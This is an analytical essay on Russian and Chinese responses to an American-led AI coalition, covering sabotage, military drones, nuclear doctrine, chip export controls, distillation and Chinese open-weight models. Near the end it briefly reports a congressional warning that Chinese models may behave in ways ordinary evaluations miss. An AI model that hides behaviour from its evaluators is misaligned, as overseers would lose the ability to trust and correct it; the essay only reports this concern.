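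Putin has also tried to organise cooperation through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil. In December 2024 he announced an AI alliance of research and business bodies from BRICS and other countries, and in 2026 he proposed linking partners' computing and energy infrastructure. Russia has joined the World AI Cooperation Organization as well. It can offer these partners nuclear power stations, mathematicians and diplomatic support, but it needs chips from them. Partners that have chips can also work with other countries. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is in both BRICS and Pax Silica.

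### Military AI from the war in Ukraine

Russia has had more success with AI on the battlefield, where it does not need a frontier model. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes the V2U, a reconnaissance drone that uses a small Nvidia computer to recognise terrain and fly without satellite navigation. Other drones lock onto a target and steer themselves for the last stretch, so jamming the operator's signal no longer stops them. A unit called Rubicon combines intercepted signals and other data to find Ukrainian drone operators, whom Russian forces then kill.

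Sokolov, a Ukrainian analyst, considers Russia both dangerous and backward, and his evidence supports both judgements. Russia's systems work, and its army has had years of combat in which to improve them. But the systems rely on open foreign models and imported parts, many of them smuggled. They could increase the coalition's losses in an attack on Russia or its neighbours, but they would not protect Russia from a coalition that outgrew it economically or could break into its networks.

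### Cyber operations and sabotage

Russia has shown that it will damage Western infrastructure. In 2017 its military intelligence service, the GRU, released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and the malware spread worldwide and caused about $10 billion in damage. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled satellite modems across Ukraine and cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines.

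Physical sabotage has followed. In July 2024 parcels with incendiary devices caught fire at courier depots in Leipzig and Birmingham, and European investigators traced the plot to people working for the GRU. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway that carries supplies to Ukraine, and Poland's prime minister blamed Russian intelligence. Moscow denies involvement. Such attacks need little more than money, a messaging app and recruits who may not know whom they are working for.

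None of these operations was an attempt to slow down AI. They are good evidence that Russia is willing to take risks with civilian infrastructure, but much weaker evidence that it could delay a large AI programme. Malware is also hard to confine to its intended targets. NotPetya infected Russian companies too, including Rosneft.

Moscow seems to pay attention to its opponents' limits. After the parcel fires, White House aides warned Putin's advisers that Washington would hold Russia responsible if a device brought down an aircraft, the New York Times reported in January 2025. The fires then appeared to stop. This suggests that Russia wanted to harass its opponents without starting a war, though one episode does not prove that warnings work.

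### Nuclear weapons

Russian strategists' fear of losing the ability to retaliate long predates AI. For more than two decades, Russian generals have argued that accurate American missiles might one day destroy most of Russia's arsenal, leaving missile defences to intercept the rest. AI could strengthen both parts of that argument by helping to find mobile launchers and by coordinating the interceptors. In January 2026 Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the general staff, and the defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov wrote that constant surveillance had turned the battlefield into a "total extermination zone". They were discussing tanks, but truck-mounted missile launchers are also vulnerable to constant surveillance.

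Missile defence is the best precedent for how Russia might respond. The United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002 and later planned bases in Romania and Poland. In 2012 General Nikolai Makarov, then chief of the general staff, threatened to destroy the European sites pre-emptively. Russia never attacked them, and both bases opened. Instead it developed weapons to get past the defences. In 2018 Putin unveiled several, including the Poseidon torpedo, the manoeuvring Avangard glide vehicle and the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile. In October 2025 he announced successful tests of Poseidon and Burevestnik.

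So when Russia believed a rival's technology put its deterrent at risk, it threatened a preventive attack and then developed weapons to get past that technology. But missile defence improved slowly, and Russia had sixteen years between the end of the treaty and Putin's announcement. A sudden advance in AI might leave it much less time to respond.

Russia's arms programme for 2027–2036 includes AI for strategic nuclear forces and command systems, according to Sokolov. This could speed up retaliation but also make a false alarm more dangerous.

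Nuclear threats are also poorly suited to most of what the coalition might do. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use if an enemy disrupts critical sites that its nuclear retaliation depends on, or if a conventional attack critically threatens the country's sovereignty. Neither condition clearly covers economic isolation or an American model that is better than everyone else's. Even direct attacks on its nuclear forces have not led Russia to use nuclear weapons. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones, some partly guided by AI, destroyed about ten Russian military aircraft by American estimates, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia responded with conventional strikes.

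### Does weakness give Russia more reason to disrupt?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines whether China would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, and remarks in passing that Russia may have more reason to, because it "cannot otherwise compete in AI". China can hope to catch up, which makes sabotage less urgent, and it has a large AI industry that the United States could attack in return. Russia has no realistic hope of catching up and little AI industry to lose. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that is far enough behind stops gambling, but this gives little reassurance about Russia because the model leaves out the option of sabotage.

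Russia has little to lose in AI, but it wouldn't necessarily gain from attacking American AI. It would first have to believe that American AI threatened its survival. Putin's public statements mostly express a different fear, and his nuclear weapons give him a reason to doubt that the threat is that serious. If he did delay the Americans, China would most likely take the lead, and Russia already depends on China for most of its imported chips and some of its models. Putin might prefer a Chinese lead to American dominance, but it would hardly give him the sovereignty he talks about.

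Russia's own plans for AI also give it a reason for restraint, though a weaker one. Putin wants AI used throughout the economy, partly to make up for a shrinking workforce, and he needs foreign technology to do it. Russia therefore has reason to protect its access to open models and chips, but little reason to spare a closed American laboratory whose models Russians cannot use.

The practical difficulty of sabotage is probably the bigger obstacle. Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it delays American development by at least six months. Ukraine, fighting an open war next door, needed several nights of drone strikes to damage sites holding 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, and most services were running again about a month later. Russia would have to do far more damage to a far larger industry across an ocean, while keeping its role deniable. Arson and hacking could raise the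 coalition's security costs and delay particular projects. An attack big enough to stop the leader would be hard to deny, and Moscow would then face the war with the United States that it has so far been careful to avoid.

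## Building faster and relying less on the coalition

China has far more resources to build with than Russia, and its most visible response to American pressure has been to make its own chips. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, because Chinese companies had little reason to buy worse domestic ones. Export controls made slower Chinese chips a sensible purchase, because relying on a foreign supplier is risky if Washington can stop its deliveries. The sales help fund better chips, the government adds subsidies, and engineers adapt their software to the hardware they can get.

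The controls slow the development of China's models by leaving its laboratories short of compute, but they also speed up the growth of its chip industry. Which effect matters more depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance of power between states. Neither effect shows that China is racing to AGI, an idea that The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls misleading.

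### From the 2022 controls to the 2026 rule

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls. SMIC, one of its two largest chip manufacturers, dates from 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that two rounds of American action greatly sped up these efforts. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China. In October 2022 and in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Beijing then tried to build nearly the whole supply chain in China, including chipmaking machines.

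The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and later let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. The rule of 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again by covering remote access to data centres.

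According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where US officials think buyers may be passing them on.

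The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as closing a loophole. It also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which is a strange choice if Washington wants Beijing to believe it is only protecting sensitive technology.

### How many chips China makes

Chinese chipmakers had 41% of their home market in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Huawei's increase made up for only about half of Nvidia's decline, although most smaller Chinese suppliers grew too.

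Chip counts also overstate Huawei's strength, because each of its chips is less powerful than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and if Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, the total computing power it produces could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. As memory supplies improve, the chips' weaker performance will become the main problem, and Epoch expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

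The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's compute in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, the figure Anthropic also cites, but it generously assumes that Huawei will make two million chips. At the pace of the first half, Huawei would ship only about 1.1 million in China. The newest Chinese chips are also not yet the usual choice for training the most advanced models, which Nvidia still dominated according to Li's July report, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

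Manufacturing capacity is growing quickly, however. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. (A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into many chips.) A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Huawei also connects hundreds of its chips into one large system, which uses more electricity but partly makes up for each chip's weaker performance.

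### Building models with less compute

Chinese companies have less money for AI than American ones, as well as fewer chips. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. So lifting the export controls would not remove all of the American advantage in compute.

Scarcity has pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. Many of these models process each piece of text using only some of their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Others store those numbers less precisely or handle long documents with methods that need less computing. American laboratories use these techniques too, but Chan thinks they are much more central to Chinese research because Chinese laboratories have less choice.

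The results have been impressive. In April Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones, and in July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the American leaders. But a company needs compute to serve customers as well as to train models. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported that Moonshot soon had to stop taking new subscriptions because it did not have enough compute.

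The new rule may slow Chinese developers down more. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects that interval to at least double if it loses all overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If American laboratories kept up their pace and each Moonshot release caught up as far as before, a doubled interval would leave the company up to six months further behind just before each new release, which would not necessarily double its lag.

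Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November but missed that date. One source expected the new rule to delay it until early 2027 or later. Z.AI instead released an improved version of a 750-billion-parameter model and says it performs as well as models about three or four times the size. If that is accurate, the company has partly made up for the shortage through better engineering, but it still wants the larger model.

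### Using the leader's work

Smuggled chips and rented data centres can look like ordinary business. The Business Times, citing the New York Times, reports that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes claims that Moonshot both used export-controlled Nvidia hardware and copied abilities from American models while developing Kimi K3.

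The copying method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project it covered, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's models. A developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it as often as it likes.

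Sources disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Chan also thinks distillation improves models only up to a point and notes that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

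OpenAI and Anthropic have recently made distillation harder, and a source partly blamed their safeguards for the delay to Z.AI's large model. Distillation therefore seems to matter quite a lot for at least one leading developer. If Chinese laboratories keep pace over the next year despite the safeguards, that would support those who stress Chinese engineering.

Beijing encourages distillation as a cheap way to put AI into factories, but the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to companies to copy American models. When US officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

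Espionage could help a rival more than distillation, because a thief might obtain a system's design and not just its answers. There is little public evidence of such espionage. Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer, stole documents about the company's AI chips. A jury convicted him of economic espionage, but The Wire China reported that a California judge later overturned that verdict. Successful spying often stays hidden for years, as Klaus Fuchs's did, so the lack of proven cases is weak evidence of how much is going on.

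### Is China racing to AGI?

China has something close to a crash programme for chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, especially in semiconductors. Nobody has shown that China has a similar programme for AGI.

China's official targets are mostly about using AI. The AI+ plan, which the cabinet issued in August 2025, set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, but its only instruction is for researchers to "explore pathways" towards it, and the term does not appear in the plan's summary.

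Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that the Chinese government sees wide adoption and frontier research as supporting each other, and disagrees that China cares mainly about applications. The science and education ministries backed a Beijing institute for AGI in 2020, several provinces have subsidised AGI projects, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Companies have been more explicit. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

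Johnson shows that official interest in AGI is real and growing. But Xi was talking about AI as a whole, and provincial competitions fall far short of a national crash programme. The evidence is hard to interpret partly because the same Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI in 2017, but not in the 2026 plan, which mentions general-purpose models separately.

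In the newsletter ChinaTalk, she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", interested in AGI but not convinced that it will change everything. She also finds that many Chinese scientists have their own idea of how AI could improve itself. American laboratories mostly expect AI to write code, take over AI research and design its successors. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.AI, instead describes a system that understands the physical world, acts in it through a robot body and learns from the results. Zheng Nanning, a professor with a similar view of AGI, briefed the Politburo in April 2025.

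This approach suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. It would also take longer, since a robot has to wait for things to happen in the physical world. Qian suspects that the shortage of compute helped make the idea attractive, along with official priorities and sincere belief.

But Chinese laboratories, like American ones, are using AI to develop AI, usually without describing it as a path to AGI. The developer MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Qian therefore warns against judging China's progress by how often its officials and companies mention AGI.

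How Beijing allocates its chips may be a better guide. A government racing to AGI would probably give most of its best chips to one or two projects. As far as outsiders can tell, China still spreads them among many competing companies, some of which cannot serve all their customers. A secret programme is possible, but it would have to take a large share of China's small chip supply without anyone noticing.

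### What a race would risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should avoid provoking a Chinese bid for superintelligence because a race carries three risks.

- **Being overtaken.** At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. An American programme that draws China into a serious race could therefore bring about a Chinese victory that would not otherwise have happened.
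- **War.** A race could encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions and could make them fear a sudden shift in power. Scepticism about superintelligence may make a preventive attack less likely, since leaders will not risk a nuclear war over something they consider science fiction. That protection would weaken if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves.
- **Loss of control.** Developers in a hurry have less time for safety research and more reason to keep their work secret. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. If leaders think losing to a rival is as bad as extinction, they may accept a large chance of disaster.

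Advocates of the coalition can answer that the risk of being overtaken is a reason to try harder, and that a large lead would leave time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would use the time for safety.

This matters most if American policy changes what China does. Rendall and colleagues think it could, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". They also take the relaxed rules on H200 chips as a sign that Washington itself was not racing consistently. The rule on remote access, released the month after their article, weakens that point.

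### Would China have done it anyway?

As with the Soviet bomb, outside pressure explains the speed of China's chip programme better than its existence. China's 2014 chip plan and 2017 national AI plan both came years before the controls, so American pressure did not create the ambition. Yet Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia for as long as they could get its best chips, despite years of official encouragement to buy at home. The controls gave those companies their own reason to change suppliers, which official encouragement had not done.

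Either fear or ambition could explain China's behaviour when pressure has eased. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its weaker H20 chip in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. An ambitious government would do this to protect its own chipmakers, as would a frightened one that had learned the supply could stop again. Either way, the coalition probably cannot undo the acceleration by relaxing its controls.

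This does not mean the controls have failed. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) think the latest controls reduce China's access to chips now while giving Beijing another reason to develop its own, and Chan expects the same pattern over the longer term. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and American labs closing off, at about the same time, several methods Chinese developers relied on. If decisive advances in AI come before 2030, when Epoch expects Huawei still to be years behind, the delay could help the coalition a great deal. If they come much later, the coalition may face a rival with its own supply chain and much less to lose from further controls.

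The case that the coalition has pushed China towards AGI is weaker. DeepSeek and Z.AI have commercial and scientific reasons to pursue it, and ChatGPT's success would have drawn Chinese companies into large models even without export controls. The chip shortage may even have steered some researchers towards slower approaches. Rendall and colleagues warn mainly about what Beijing might do next. The clearest sign that they were right would be Beijing taking scarce chips from companies and giving them to a single state project.

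## Open-weight models as an answer to exclusion

Chinese laboratories are short of chips, yet they give away many of the models they train. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify their trained parameters, or weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access through servers they control. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba have all released strong open-weight models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) names DeepSeek V4, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the recent ones.

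The coalition's plan depends on having something that other countries want and cannot get elsewhere. A free model that is nearly as good as the coalition's makes membership less valuable and puts pressure on the leader's prices. It may also draw developers towards Chinese hardware. Washington cannot take the model away from people who have already downloaded it.

### The value of membership

A free model can make a country better off outside the coalition, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the coalition's best AI is worth 100 to a country, and joining takes away 30 through fees, lost trade with China and political conditions. If the country has no other source of AI, joining leaves it 70 better off. Now suppose it can download a Chinese model worth 85 and run it for 10. Staying outside is then worth 75, which is 5 more than joining, so the coalition would have to improve its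 terms. But if the coalition's AI becomes worth 200 while the free model stays the same, joining is worth 170 and the country should join. The free model therefore has to stay fairly close to the frontier to do the coalition much harm.

By the middle of 2026 the best Chinese models were fairly close to the best American ones. Zhang Yiyi's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), in the state newspaper *Global Times*, relayed an Axios report that American companies were turning to Chinese open models because they were cheaper and, in the case of Kimi K3, just about as good. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) judged GLM-5.2 almost as proficient as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Webster, however, cites an analysis by the American and British governments that found recent top Chinese models lagging significantly in offensive cyber capability.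 Both judgements could be right, because offensive capability requires exploiting vulnerabilities as well as finding them.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many organisations use these models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run copies without telling the developer. Download figures can mislead too, since they don't show how much each copy is used. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track. It attributed their popularity to low cost, near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

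If companies in the coalition's leading country find these models good enough, poorer countries probably will too. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in its *Sharper* (2026) that they are growing in popularity around the world. But there is little sign so far that free models have kept countries out of the coalition. Pax Silica kept adding members while Chinese models spread, and a government can sign its declaration and still download Qwen. For now, open models seem to give members a way to hedge, which should strengthen their bargaining position when Washington asks more of them.

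### Prices and profits

Keeping the coalition's lead takes a lot of money, and much of it comes from companies that expect to sell AI at a profit. Free models threaten those profits because any cloud company can host them and compete on price. Chinese developers also undercut American firms with their own paid services. DeepSeek, for instance, cut its prices by up to 60% in September 2026, according to a headline on Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

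The House committee concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance the market demanded. This is good evidence that Chinese developers are winning customers, but it does not show how much revenue OpenAI or Anthropic has lost, because some of those customers would never have paid American prices. American technology companies are also still spending so heavily that cheap Chinese models have clearly not deprived the industry of investment.

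### Chinese formats and chips

A popular open model can help sell the hardware it runs best on. Marina Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, writes that DeepSeek's V4, released on 24 April 2026, reportedly works closely with chips from the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a Harvard researcher, says that DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips and did not train it on Nvidia hardware before its release. He asks what would happen to American influence if DeepSeek and Huawei built a complete system of chips, models and applications at home and then exported it to developing countries.

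In October DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to run its models. Each release makes it easier for outside engineers to learn Chinese tools first and write programs that work with them.

This is currently the weakest part of the case. Anyone can adapt open weights to run on Nvidia chips, so a country can use a Chinese model without buying Chinese hardware. Huawei also has few chips to spare for export, which may be why Sberbank's request for Chinese chips failed. Chen's question will matter more if Chinese chip production catches up with demand.

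### Nothing to switch off

By early July, the US government had removed the controls it imposed in June 2026 on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. Even so, the episode showed customers in allied countries that they could lose a model overnight because of a decision they had no part in. A company running downloaded weights on its own machines does not face that risk, because neither Washington nor the developer can remove the model from its servers.

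American rules can push countries towards open models. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing system controlled exports of the weights of advanced models trained on American-controlled hardware, unless developers published those weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this exemption gave countries in the system's middle tier a reason to favour open-source development to escape American control. Washington did not enforce the system, but any later one that controls closed models and exempts open ones would create the same incentive.

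The protection covers only the version a user already has. Models become outdated quickly, so a government that downloaded V4 to avoid depending on Washington will want V5 from a company that answers to Beijing.

### Di Dongsheng's argument

The Chinese political scientist Di Dongsheng made a strategic case for openness in September 2025. Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials from the foreign ministry and the state planning agency. His essay, which the newsletter Sinification translated as *China's AI Strategy*, begins by contrasting the two countries' ambitions.

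He writes that Americans pursue AI as Daoists once pursued immortality. In his account, they expect a general-purpose model to reach sudden enlightenment, the "singularity", after which it would outdo the best experts in every field, improve itself ever faster and crush any rival, so they fear that China will get there first. He says Chinese companies treat AI more like a skilled craftsman and put it to work in mines, ports, factories and hospitals where customers will pay for it. He admits that some, such as DeepSeek, are also working on general-purpose AI, but says they do so openly while American laboratories keep their models closed.

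Di thinks this openness keeps "thwarting the monopolistic ambitions" of American companies. By letting the rest of the world use its models for free, China wins over more countries and developers. He compares this to "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's strategy in the Chinese civil war of building strength in rural areas before attacking the cities. In this comparison, the American market is the city and the developing world is the countryside.

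China is behind in computing power, but he expects it to compete aggressively in chips within five years, and he thinks slow growth in electricity supply will hold the United States back. In algorithms, he expects the United States to have better researchers and China to have many more. Data and cash flow may decide the contest. More than six billion people live outside the two countries, and the side whose AI gets data and revenue from more of them will improve faster.

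His main recommendation is therefore that China use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, including driverless cars, medical systems and even military ones. He says it should take these markets at the lowest possible cost, "even at a loss if necessary". He also wants Chinese developers to keep offering open and free models, to lower AI prices as Chinese factories lowered the price of manufactured goods.

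Di doubts that the singularity will ever come, and suspects that AI's abilities will keep approaching it without reaching it. He also suspects that the dream of superintelligence is mostly a comfort to an American industry under pressure from Chinese competitors. He expects the investment boom to turn into a frenzy and then collapse before 2030, and advises investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency.

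China's open-weight strategy depends on doubt that AI will leap ahead suddenly. If AI improves gradually, a cheap model a few months behind the best will satisfy most countries, and China can win without having the best model. If one laboratory makes a sudden leap, those countries will be using models far behind the best. Some of Di's evidence is already out of date. He reported that some firms found AI slower at writing code than their programmers, but five months later MiniMax was using AI to write most of its new code.

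Di's argument also has an internal problem. He wants data and cash flow from six billion people, but a developer gets neither when somebody else downloads and hosts its model. Free models can spread Chinese technology and make a company famous. To get the data and cash flow that Di thinks will decide the contest, the company also has to sell a service.

Di's essay also bears on how dangerous the coalition's lead would be, because a strategist who expects no sudden leap in AI has no reason to fear losing everything at once, and so has little reason to attack an American project. Di recognizes American ambitions for monopoly and proposes to respond by competing for customers.

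### Why companies give their models away

The House committee calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to expand global dependence. It adds that efforts to make money from that dependence have begun. President Xi's July 2026 promise to "encourage open source and openness" supports this view, as does the fact that officials could have stopped any of the big releases.

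Webster is more cautious. He traces Xi's wording to the 2017 national AI plan, which predates large language models, and notes that the same speech called for security and control. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims.

Companies have their own reasons to release open-weight models. Releasing R1 in January 2025 made the little-known DeepSeek famous around the world, and other start-ups saw that such attention could attract investors and researchers. A shortage of chips is another reason, because a laboratory that cannot both train its next model and serve everyone who wants the current one loses less by letting others host it. Moonshot was in this position when it had to turn away new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3.

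The order of events suggests that companies started releasing open-weight models and the state then saw the value of doing so. Webster thinks R1 probably surprised many Chinese officials. Eight months later, Di was still urging the government to pay for the spread of Chinese AI, which would be odd if the government had been directing the whole effort from the start. State support may nevertheless be keeping the effort going now.

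Companies that release open-weight models because they lack chips and fame may stop once they have enough of both. If Beijing valued openness mainly as a way to counter American dominance, it would then have to pay them to continue.

### Free weights still need chips

Downloading a model is free, but running a large one is expensive. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 35 chips, or 18 after compressing each parameter to half a byte. Serving many people at once takes more chips. According to Webster, the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars.

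The coalition keeps some control over countries that use Chinese models because its members supply most of the world's best chips. Washington could refuse to license the chips or press a cloud company to stop hosting a Chinese model. Small open models need far less hardware, but they are further from the frontier and do less to replace what the coalition offers.

### Beijing's new controls

Some models may be too dangerous or too valuable for China to give away, because its enemies can use a published model too and nobody can recall it. Webster doubts that officials worry much about dissidents using open models, because the state already watches the internet closely. He thinks the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds about releasing models openly, though it evidently had not by August 2026.

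Beijing began to tighten control over Chinese AI in 2026. A few days after the release of V4, the state planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. In the summer, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials also considered making leaks of AI technology a national security offence, according to RANE.

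The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the Chinese text, explains that a large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
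- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

China would ban the export of models trained on what it calls its core data. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would not cover technology that is already public or foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The controls would cover new open releases, but the commerce ministry lists these among the cases for automatic licensing.

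Companies have had to register such exports since the day the draft appeared. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that both companies registered for open release and overseas use within a week of that date. ifeng's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent and some forthcoming models. It quotes a start-up founder who said that smaller companies had held back abroad because they had to guess what the rules allowed.

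So open releases have continued, and the paperwork is light. But the conditions apply to exactly the models that could weaken the coalition. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which TIMEWELL puts at about 2.4 trillion parameters, would both exceed the size limit if released today. The top-ten condition would cover almost any open model good enough to compete with the leading American ones. The licence is automatic now, but officials could later refuse it. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can stop open releases, though it isn't doing so.

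The exemption for online services fits Di's emphasis on data and cash flow, since a service brings in both and keeps the weights in China. It fits much less well with using openness to answer exclusion, because Beijing can switch off a Chinese service as easily as Washington cut off Anthropic's customers. A government choosing between Chinese and American services would be choosing which country could cut off its access.

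### The American debate over Chinese models

American officials have looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) described regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings. The Commerce Department had studied adding several Chinese laboratories to the entity list the year before. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that it had not done so by mid-October, though procurement bans were part of the American response. In November, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. Officials hoped that embarrassment would discourage companies from using it, without angering Beijing or American business.

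Supporters of restrictions make two main arguments, one about security and one about dependence. On security, the House committee warns that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and Daniel Remler of CNAS argues that the spread of advanced Chinese systems endangers the United States whichever country is ahead. On dependence, the committee compares open models to cheap telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and taxpayers later spent billions of dollars removing it.

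The comparison is only partly convincing. Replacing a model can also be expensive once a company has built products around it, and hidden flaws are a worry in both cases. But a company can run downloaded weights on a server with no connection to China, and can usually change models without replacing equipment.

Restrictions would also raise costs for the American companies that chose these models to save money, and would not limit the models' use elsewhere. They would also confirm what many people in China already believe. Chinese experts told Global Times that a ban would show that the United States is anxious about losing a monopoly, and China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) objected in July to threats of sanctions over distillation.

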